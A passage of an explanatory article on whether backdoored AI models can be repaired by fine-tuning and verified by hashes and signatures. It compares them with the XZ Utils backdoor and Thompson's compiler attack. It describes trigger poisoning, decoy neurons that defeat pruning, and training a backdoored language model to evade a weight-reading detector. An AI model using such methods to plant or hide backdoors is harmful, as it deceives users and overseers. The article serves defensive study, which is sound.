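# Can a backdoored AI model be repaired by retraining and integrity checks, as software is repaired by patching?

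## The claim that a backdoored model can be repaired and checked like software

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular input appears. Someone plants it during training or by altering the finished model. The model otherwise works normally. When software engineers find a backdoor in a program, they delete the malicious code, ship a corrected version and give users a way to check that they received the right file. Researchers disagree about how much of this process works for a trained model, and the answer affects anyone who downloads a model that a stranger trained.

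### Weights, triggers and two measurements

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored traffic-sign classifier that recognised American street signs correctly in normal use. When a stop sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign.

The classifier is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by other numbers, adds an offset and applies a fixed non-linear function φ:

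a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The values w and b are the model's weights (strictly, b is a "bias", but people usually count it as a weight). They make up nearly all of the model file, and none of them is a rule about stop signs. A training program sets them by running labelled photographs through the network, measuring with a loss function how far each output is from the correct label, and adjusting the weights to reduce the total loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with far less data.

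Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by adding photographs of signs with the sticker on them to the training set and giving those photographs the wrong label. Training then reduced the loss on the correctly labelled examples and the poisoned ones together. No one wrote code to check for the sticker, which is the trigger. The model learned to detect it, and that ability is encoded somewhere in the same weights the model uses to recognise signs.

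The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. If it classifies 950 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limits, its ASR is 0.95. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The backdoor reduced the sign classifier's clean accuracy by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested it on private photographs would have accepted it.

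Language models behave the same way. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned versions, adding a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question makes the model agree with the wrong suggestion. The attack success rate is close to 1.00, and accuracy on questions without the phrase is about 0.88, as it is in models without the backdoor.

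### The claim and its two halves

The strongest version of the claim is that training put the backdoor into the weights, so training can remove it. On this view, a short run of fine-tuning on clean data overwrites the association between trigger and misbehaviour with little loss of accuracy. The defender then fingerprints and signs the repaired file so that anyone who later uses the model can confirm that it is the repaired version. No single author defends the whole claim; different people defend the parts about retraining and integrity checks, mostly without referring to each other.

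In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) make the boldest case that a backdoored model can be repaired. They kept training backdoored image classifiers on clean images while varying the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) between large and small values. The large steps remove the model's response to the trigger, and the small ones preserve its accuracy on clean images. On a classifier of small photographs with a trigger blended faintly into the image, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.997 to 0.082, and clean accuracy afterwards was 0.937. The repair took less than six minutes on one graphics processor.

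For language models, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *Patcher* repairs that start from a single bad answer sent in by a user. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, write that vendors can patch language models "much like software". Their patch is a prefix, a short block of trained numbers placed before every input. It adds 0.003% to the parameters of a Llama-2 model and leaves the existing weights unchanged. They tested it on toxicity, bias and harmful requests, and it may be a sensible product for those uses. A backdoor in the weights would still be there, and anyone who ran the model without the prefix would be running the original model.

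The second half of the claim, that a model can be checked like software, comes from people who work on software supply chains. They use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a certain hash. Google (2025) released a library for signing models together with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Its announcement stated that, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker claim that users can verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.

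Both halves of the claim rest on the more general view that "AI is a type of software system", as Lai and Spring put it in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They want AI developers to adopt the standard catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities and to list models in the component inventories that accompany software, though they grant that problems specific to AI will remain even then. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly proposes that communities update, test and version models as they already do with code.

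People trust a good software patch because they can answer four questions about it. The same four apply to any repaired model.

1. **Is the cause found?** In a program the cause is a set of malicious lines, as in the XZ Utils compression library, whose maintainers could delete them. In a model it would be the poisoned training data, or the weights that carry the behaviour.
2. **Is the backdoor removed or only suppressed?** Any change to the weights meant to remove a backdoor is a purification, and whatever survives it and lets the backdoor return is a residual backdoor. A low ASR is compatible with both outcomes. Gao and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one reported failure may suppress that symptom while the trigger keeps working in other contexts.
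3. **Is everything else left intact?** *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes overall clean accuracy from the preservation of benign behaviour. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right before a repair and 900 after it. The repair may have broken 100 images that used to work and fixed 100 others, and the average would not move.
4. **Can a third party confirm it?** The confirmation should not depend on trusting whoever made the repair.

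### The case against the comparison

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) made an early case that machine learning does not fit this routine, and asked how the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities would have to change. Their policy brief, *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers weaknesses of every kind. It is now partly a historical document, because it dates from March 2022, before ChatGPT.

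Its central argument is that data shapes a model's behaviour, so there is rarely a local error to correct. A traditional vulnerability, by contrast, usually comes from a programmer's mistake, which a small local change to the code corrects once someone finds it.

Lohn and Hoffman therefore expected fixes to be partial and expensive. Their main example is a competition to defend image classifiers against subtle noise that makes them misclassify. The winning entry was trained on more than a billion additional images, but its accuracy dropped from 79% to 62%, and the noise still caused misclassifications more than half the time. They also recall that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, then its largest language model, and decided that fixing it was not worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

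A third worry was about fine-tuned copies of a model. A software vendor sends every user the same patch and publishes its hash, and a security team can see from version numbers which machines still need it. Once users fine-tune a model, each copy has its own weights and hash, so one patch no longer works for all of them and nobody can look up which copies are vulnerable.

Some of these arguments are now weaker than others. The evidence on cost comes from noise attacks, which exploit a weakness that image classifiers have even when nobody has tampered with them, so it is a poor guide to the cost of repairing planted behaviour. Later the same year, Sha and colleagues reported repairs that took minutes, at least on small classifiers. The argument about copies applies only to customised models, because unmodified copies of a public release all have the same hash.

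The point that a backdoor is not a local error has better support. Khilar built a detector that examines a fine-tuned model's weights and often identifies part of the trigger phrase. But when Khilar reset every weight the detector had examined to its value before fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, though the first eight layers together were. Knowing the trigger greatly helps a defender, but it does not identify a part of the model that can be removed to fix it.

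*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors in advanced models, argues that poisoned training data is harder to detect than altered software. Developers of ordinary software write explicit instructions, and security tools can flag a changed one. An attacker who slips poisoned examples into training data changes no instructions. Training turns the examples into behaviour and leaves no obvious trace. The report cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Cruder methods are easier to catch. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise to weights causes a jump in the loss that developers can see in their training logs.

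Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) doubt that a defender can simply restore an earlier version of a backdoored model. Their survey, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, covers vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it and often runs it. They contrast model weights with the notes that such agents store between sessions. A defender can inspect the notes one at a time, but they say nobody can check weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. The claim about rollback is a little too strong, since a developer who kept a copy from before the poisoning can go back to it. However, the developer must know when the poisoning happened, which is hard to determine if the backdoor is hidden. Jha and colleagues call for signed weights and signed training data. They also want removal methods to supply verifiable evidence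 that the backdoor is gone, which they list as a direction for research. Such evidence would be a far stricter test than a low ASR on one known trigger.

### File integrity and behavioural integrity

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. This definition combines two properties that need different tests. File integrity means that a model's files are byte-for-byte identical to those a named party released. Behavioural integrity means that the model has no hidden behaviour, regardless of who released it.

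Hashes test file integrity. In the test *Modelstamp* (2026) describes for model files, the publisher computes d = H(A) for the original file A, the user computes d′ = H(A′) for the received file A′, and if d′ ≠ d, the two files differ. A match is unreliable if the record of d is unprotected, because an attacker could replace both the file and its recorded hash. A signature prevents this by tying the hash to the signer's key.

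None of these checks examines how the model behaves. If the maker of the backdoored stop-sign classifier signs it, every user can verify that the file is genuine, but the file still contains the backdoor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that when firms compress other people's models to make them cheaper to run, a dishonest firm can sign a backdoored version as validly as an honest one can sign its own. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, likewise notes that records of origin do not by themselves detect a backdoor that an authorised builder inserted. Google's guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on its assumption about the training infrastructure, and even trustworthy infrastructure will train a model on poisoned data if given it.

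Conversely, a model can fail the hash check and still be harmless, for example if a stray error flips one unimportant bit in its file.

File checks are the right defence against one attack, the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne describe. An intruder trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. Comparing hashes exposes the substitution at once, provided that the reference hash came from a clean model.

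Repairing a model by fine-tuning changes its weights, so the repaired model fails the check against the old hash and the defender has to publish a new one. The new hash identifies whatever the repair produced, including any backdoor that survived. This problem is milder in software because engineers can read the source code behind a new release and compare it with the old, but they can't read several billion changed weights in the same way.

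### Why testing cannot rule out a trigger

If hashes are silent on behaviour, a defender might hope to test for it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000. A trigger of three tokens is then one of

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences.

At 1,000 tests a second, trying all the three-token sequences takes about 4,000 years. A tester with a thousand times that capacity would finish in four years, but if the attacker adds one more token to the trigger, the same tester would need about 200,000 years. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments has 151,665 tokens, which gives about 28 times as many three-token sequences. These estimates assume that the tester would recognise the misbehaviour on sight and that the trigger works with any question after it.

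Testing a model on random inputs cannot rule out a backdoor. If a million randomly drawn inputs produce no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million inputs of that kind cause one. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne therefore judge that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

The counting argument rules out exhaustive search, but a defender with clues can search a much smaller space. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, accepts that searching the whole vocabulary is infeasible and uses two tendencies of backdoored language models to narrow the search. Such models often reproduce pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger, when prompted with the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message. An inexact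 trigger can also activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. According to Khilar, the resulting scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

Such clues are not always there. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free sampling from a suspect model and found that only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Attackers can also suppress the clues. Khilar's weight-reading detector identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families. Khilar then trained eight models as an attacker might, adding the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty. The detector failed on all eight, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy did not change. So when a scan finds nothing,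 the model may be clean, or the attacker may have trained it to evade the scan.

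## XZ Utils: removing a backdoor from ordinary software

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files. Its library, liblzma, comes with most Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system, such as Debian and Fedora), and other programs load it to read compressed data. In early 2024, two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor that could let an attacker in over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2024-3094, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* rates its severity 10 out of 10. Debian and openSUSE had replaced the bad version by the day the backdoor became public. If a backdoored model can be patched like software, its repair should look something like the repair of XZ Utils.

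### How a half-second delay exposed the backdoor

The backdoor was discovered almost by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described a few weeks of odd symptoms on test installations of Debian. SSH logins used too much processor time, and a tool that checks for memory errors kept reporting them. A failed login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who was not a security researcher, recorded the instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, but traced the fault to the files that the XZ project itself had released.

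The malicious code caused the delay by searching through tables of function names in memory. A poisoned classifier, like the one that misreads stop signs, has no such delay, because it performs the same multiplications whether or not the sticker is in the picture.

Other software backdoors lasted much longer. Readable source code makes it possible to find a backdoor, but only if someone inspects the code. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a CSET policy brief, describes how intruders changed the code in Juniper Networks' security products without being noticed for several years. One change was a password written into the code, which survived for two years because it looked like the debugging code that programmers often use. Juniper's own engineers could have read it at any time. In Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, a tired volunteer handed the project to a new maintainer,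 who immediately added code to steal Bitcoin. The code stole Bitcoin only when the library ran inside one particular wallet program, so most users could have tested the library without seeing anything wrong.

### Where the malicious material sat

Programmers write source code as text, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that the computer runs. The XZ project kept its source in Git, a system that records every change as a "commit". The project published each release as a tarball, an archive of source files from which distributions build their packages. The attacker split the backdoor between the Git repository and the release tarballs.

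Most of the backdoor was in the Git repository, in two files that looked like test data for the decompressor. One was named bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, and corrupt files are normal in such tests. The line that activated the backdoor was only in the release tarballs, in a build script called build-to-host.m4. Someone reading the repository would have seen two unremarkable test files and no code that used them.

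When a distribution built the package, that line ran a hidden script. The script altered the build instructions to extract ready-made machine code from the test files and put it into liblzma. When the SSH server started, this code redirected a function that the server uses to check login keys. The SSH server does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify the server to report its status to systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, and systemd's library loads liblzma.

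Like a backdoor in a model, this one stayed inactive unless certain conditions held. The build script inserted it only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines, with a particular compiler and linker, and only when building a Debian package or an RPM package, the format Fedora and openSUSE use. At run time the code checked that the program was the SSH server and that certain debugging settings were off. Freund could list the build conditions without searching through 10¹⁴ possible inputs, because the script, once unscrambled, was a series of readable tests.

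Freund had not worked out exactly what the injected code looked for in an incoming login. Others were still analyzing the code on 29 March, according to *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* (Meissner, 2024), and by then openSUSE had already withdrawn it. So the distributions removed the backdoor without knowing what input would activate it. They only needed to know which files contained it and to have an earlier version of XZ Utils without it.

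### Reverting, rebuilding and checking

Debian (2024) found compromised packages in its testing, unstable and experimental branches, starting with one uploaded on 1 February, but none in its stable releases. It went back to the code of version 5.4.5 but labelled the package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1, so that update tools, which install the highest version number, would replace the compromised package. openSUSE's rolling release had carried the compromised version from 7 to 28 March. Its maintainers built a replacement from a safe backup and numbered it 5.6.1.revertto5.4. Red Hat (2024) told people to stop using Fedora's development version until it had also gone back to 5.4.

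Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, went further and discarded every binary package it had built for the next Ubuntu release since 26 February, when the malicious code entered the project (Zemczak, 2024, *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)*). It rebuilt them all in new build environments, which delayed the beta by a week. Canonical could do this because it had the source code of every package.

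Users could check their own machines in seconds by running "xz --version", which prints the version number, or, on openSUSE, by querying the installed package by name. Freund's message also came with a detection script by Vegard Nossum.

A package's version number did not always show whether it contained the backdoor. Arch Linux first warned that its packages of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 did. A reader on the Openwall (2024) mailing list reported downloading Arch's "vulnerable" and "fixed" packages and disassembling the library in each, translating the machine code back into named instructions. The two library files differed, which is all a hash comparison would have shown, but their instructions were identical, so either both contained the backdoor or neither did. The reader concluded that neither did, since the script acted only in Debian and RPM builds. Arch Linux reached the same conclusion in an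 update to *The xz package has been backdoored*.

Removing the backdoor did not undo anything an attacker might already have done with it. Meissner warned that a break-in probably could not be detected afterwards and advised people whose SSH servers were reachable from the internet to reinstall the whole system and replace any passwords and keys stored on it.

Those removing the backdoor also had to decide which earlier version to return to. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent a long time becoming a trusted member of the project. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the project listed Jia Tan as a maintainer alongside Lasse Collin by the end of November 2022, and a month later Jia Tan was adding changes directly. Version 5.4 therefore also contained the attacker's work. In OpenCSW's *CSWxz and CVE-2024-3094*, a mailing-list discussion among people who package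 software for another operating system, one participant argued that only version 5.2 was untainted. Going back that far would have broken compatibility with other software, and the alternative was to audit more than 700 commits.

Collin did the audit, and Tukaani, the project behind XZ, published the review. It covers the changes month by month from December 2022 to March 2024, marking most of them as fine and identifying the ones that belonged to the backdoor. It also records a separate act of sabotage, in which a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file broke the test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The project released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure. Tukaani's *XZ Utils 5.6.2 (stable)* (2024) lists "Remove the backdoor" as the first entry.

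The malicious test files are still in the project's history. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) explains that erasing them would have meant dropping eight commits, and that the project kept them because they are harmless without the line that was only in the tarballs. A reader can confirm that nothing in the current program runs these files, but a defender who has fine-tuned a backdoored model can't identify the weights left over from the backdoor and show that they are inert.

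The XZ fix does well on the four questions about a patch. The cause was a known set of files and lines. The maintainers deleted them, and the rest of the program kept working because the malicious part was separate. Outsiders could check the result. Debian's *CVE-2024-3094* page lists all its current releases as fixed. These answers depend on readable text, a history that attributes each change to someone, and parts that can be removed separately, all of which code has and model weights mostly lack.

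### The attacker's signature was valid

Jia Tan, a maintainer of the project, created and signed the tarballs for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Nobody had stolen a key or swapped a file in transit, so a distribution that checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from a maintainer.

On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the tarballs from before 5.6.0, since the attacker evidently had a signing key. Jia Tan had made and signed the tarballs of 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, including 5.4.5, the release to which Debian returned. These turned out to be clean, but their signatures could not have shown this, because Jia Tan had signed the harmful tarballs too. Collin confirmed that they were clean by comparing their contents with the Git repository and accounting for each difference. The same comparison would have exposed 5.6.0, whose tarball contained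 a line that the repository did not.

### Thompson's compiler, where patching fails

Canonical presumably rebuilt its packages on fresh machines because a compromised build machine can corrupt whatever it builds. Thompson (1984), a co-creator of Unix, gave the classic account of this danger in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which described a backdoor that survives even when all the source code is clean.

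A compiler translates source code into a binary. The C compiler is itself written in C, so building a new version requires an existing compiler. Thompson first showed with a harmless example that this lets a binary hold information that its source does not. Suppose its programmers want the compiler to accept \v as the symbol for the vertical tab, character number 11. The old compiler rejects the symbol, so they write the number 11 into the source, compile it and install the result. From then on, the source can define \v as \v. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the one that built it.

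The attack uses the same mechanism:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login command and compiles it so that it also accepts a password of the attacker's choosing.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into whatever compiler comes out.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
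4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login command finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from that clean source requires the installed compiler, which puts both additions back. Every step that worked for XZ fails here because the source has no line to delete, its history may never have recorded one, and a rebuild reproduces the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

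Thompson carried out the attack. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that it subverted another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. Thompson had also tampered with the disassembler so that inspecting the binary would not reveal the attack. The attack can still disappear on its own. If the compiler's source changes so much that the hidden code no longer recognises it, the next compilation produces a clean compiler. An attacker can guard against this by planting several recognisers, each matching a different pattern.

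### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's answer is to bring in a second compiler from somewhere else. Henry Spencer had proposed the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail and tested it. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. Write c(s, X) for the binary that results from compiling s with compiler X. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. This confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself. Thompson's compiler passes this check too, so it proves nothing about malice.
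2. Compile s with T, giving B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with the result, giving B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ usually differs from A, because two compilers seldom translate the same source into the same instructions. But if T translated s faithfully, B₁ behaves as s specifies, and so does a clean A. The two must therefore produce the same output when they compile s. B₁ produces B₂, and a clean A produces a copy of itself, so B₂ is identical to a clean A. If the real A contains Thompson's additions, B₂ lacks them and the two binaries don't match.

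T only has to compile this particular source correctly, and it can be very slow. To defeat the test, an attacker would also have to plant matching code in T, and a defender can repeat the test with other compilers.

Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), proves formally that, under certain assumptions, a match shows the binary corresponds to its source. It also demonstrates the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used on Linux, and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The main practical assumption is that compiling is deterministic, so the same source always gives the same bytes. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp in the file or an ordinary bug.

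A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source, so a binary built from backdoored source will also match. Faithfully rebuilding XZ 5.6.1 from its tarball on a Debian system would have reproduced the malicious library.

### Are weights more like source code or a binary?

A model's weights resemble a binary whose source is missing. A training program produced them from data, code and settings, and people who download a model usually receive only the weights. Lohn notes that those who share a trained model do not always supply the training data, and that they could supply a clean dataset when they had used a malicious one. A user who inspected that dataset would be in the same position as someone reading the clean source of Thompson's compiler.

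The two software cases correspond to different attacks on models. Poisoned training data is like the XZ tarball, because the malicious material is in the input and an honest rebuild reproduces it. Weights that someone altered by hand or swapped for another set after training are like Thompson's compiler, because an honest rebuild from the published inputs would not reproduce them. A counterpart of diverse double-compiling could in principle catch the altered or swapped weights, though not the poisoned data, but it would need the complete training data and a training run that produces the same bytes every time.

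A model's weights are harder to inspect than a binary. Every machine instruction has a defined meaning, so the reader who disassembled Arch's packages could determine whether they contained the malicious code, and Freund could follow the instructions one by one to find it. A single weight has no meaning of its own, and tracing a model's calculation yields billions of multiplications, no single one of which checks for the trigger.

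Weights are easier to work with in another respect, because a model's owner can improve it by training it on examples of correct behaviour. An engineer who has a suspect binary and no source can replace it or try to cut out the bad part, but can't improve it this way. Retraining starts from the backdoored weights, much as Thompson's victims rebuilt their compiler with the compromised one. But the compromised compiler contained code written to restore the backdoor, while ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to do that and may well erase it. A defender has to find out by experiment whether it does. Debian's maintainers didn't have to, because they could go back to version 5.4.5.

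## Image classifiers: retraining, and how quickly the backdoor returns

In 2018, researchers developed the first repairs that clearly worked on image classifiers. A few minutes of retraining often cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to a few per cent. But in 2024 a research group gave repaired classifiers a little more training that included a handful of triggered images, and most of the backdoors came back.

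### Fine-pruning

Each layer of a network consists of neurons that each output a number. In many image classifiers that number is max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus its offset. A neuron whose z is negative outputs zero and has no effect on later layers. Gu and colleagues had noticed that road signs with stickers activate some neurons that stay inactive on ordinary signs. A network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and the backdoor seemed to use the spare ones.

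*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this observation into a repair. The defender runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's average activity. The defender then deletes neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active, and stops once accuracy on clean images has dropped by more than 4%. In a face recogniser that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0%. In a road-sign detector with a Post-it note as the trigger, the ASR fell only from 98% to 35%.

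An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, deleted its least active neurons, trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and then put the deleted ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons therefore removes the decoys first. In a face recogniser whose backdoor was triggered by sunglasses, accuracy on clean images was below 23% by the time pruning had disabled the backdoor.

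Fine-tuning alone has a different weakness, which is that it can leave some weights as the attacker set them. Training changes each weight w by −η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, a tiny change to its weights doesn't affect its output, so ∂L/∂w = 0 and the weights don't change. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 92% for the road-sign backdoor and 44% for a backdoor in a spoken-digit recogniser.

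Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning deletes a backdoor that sits in neurons clean images rarely activate. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean images often activate, fine-tuning on clean images changes those neurons' weights. The attack success rate fell to 0% for faces, 2% for spoken digits and 29% for road signs. Against the attack with decoys, it fell to 0%, 0% and 37%. The rates for road signs are higher partly because any wrong label counted as a success there.

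Liu and colleagues found it surprising, by the standards of software security, that retraining works at all. They knew of no way to reimplement part of a program automatically, whereas a network can relearn part of its task from examples. But they offered no guarantee that retraining would remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and an attacker might find weights that training on clean data changes only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact. Adding random noise to the weights first would make this harder. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the defender would in effect be training from scratch.

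### Neural Cleanse

Fine-pruning is done without knowing what the trigger looks like. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), tried to reconstruct the trigger first. They reasoned that making a model label every image from every other class as, say, "speed limit" should normally take a large change to the images, but in a backdoored model a change the size of a sticker is enough.

The method describes any trigger by a pattern Δ, which is a set of pixel colours, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Applying the trigger to an image x gives

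x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so the pattern replaces the image where m = 1 and leaves it alone where m = 0. For each class y in turn, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the loss for classifying the altered images as y, so it is small when the trigger works. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in class y.

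The search yields one candidate trigger per class, and a backdoored class should have an unusually small one. To decide what counts as unusual, the method takes the median mask size and then the median distance from it, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. A class's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

and the method flags any class with a small mask and an index above 2. Suppose the median mask covers 70 pixels and the MAD is 10. A class with a 16-pixel mask then has an index of 54 / 14.8, or about 3.6.

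All six backdoored models in the study had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. The method also flagged 23 classes that the backdoor did not target in one of the backdoored models, a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Later repair methods also tend to remove things that are not part of a backdoor, so a removal is poor evidence that the method found one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which selected directions to remove even from models that had no backdoor. Removing them usually did little harm, but it lowered one model's score at answering questions about images from 71.0 to 66.9.

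To repair a model, Wang and colleagues took a sample of the training images, usually a tenth of them, and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the sample, keeping the correct labels. They then trained the model on the sample for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They also tried the same training with clean images only.

| Backdoored model | ASR before | ASR after training on the reconstructed trigger | ASR after training on clean images only | Clean accuracy before and after, reconstructed trigger |
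|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| Road signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Faces, "Trojan Square" | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Faces, "Trojan Watermark" | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

Retraining on clean images alone had almost no effect on the backdoors in the first four models, where the attacker had poisoned the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Sha and colleagues that fine-tuning is all a defender needs. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) also write, in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, that plain fine-tuning cannot remove strong backdoors such as a trigger blended across the whole image, but Sha and colleagues did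 suppress backdoors of that type. The training schedule most likely explains the difference, since Sha and colleagues deliberately used large learning rates for part of the run. Because "fine-tuning" covers procedures with very different effects, knowing that a model has been fine-tuned is little help in judging whether its backdoor remains.

The attacker had added the backdoors in the two Trojan models to finished models by targeting particular neurons, and the reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real ones. For Trojan Square, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstruction only 311, in a different part of the image. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair this model by pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer instead of retraining it, the ASR of the reconstructed trigger fell to 10.1%, but the ASR of the real trigger was still 87.3%. A defender without the real trigger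 could measure only the first rate.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on road-sign images 32 pixels wide, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels or when an attacker had put separate backdoors into more than 8 of the 43 classes. Newer attacks also survive the repair. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran Neural Cleanse against eight attacks on a small image classifier. It reduced the ASR of a simple patch attack to 1.4%, but left two "clean-label" attacks at 99.6% and 80.9%. In these attacks the poisoned training images carry correct labels, so a person checking the data sees nothing mislabelled.

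### The retuning test

By 2024, several newer methods could bring the ASR of common backdoors below 5%. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a low ASR means the backdoor is gone. They trained the repaired model a little more, with a few triggered images in the data, and measured how quickly the ASR recovered.

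The experiments used three standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), with up to four kinds of backdoor planted in each. BadNet uses a small checkerboard patch in a corner as its trigger, Blended uses faint noise over the whole image, and SSBA uses a different, barely visible trigger for every image. The fourth, LC, is a clean-label attack. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images.

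Min and colleagues then purified the models with five methods. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) builds on fine-pruning, and BTI-DBF, like Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger. The other three, FST, FT-SAM and I-BAU, are elaborate forms of fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers added *exact purification*, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images that contain it. Real defenders can't count on knowing the trigger, but this method indicates what a thorough repair would look like.

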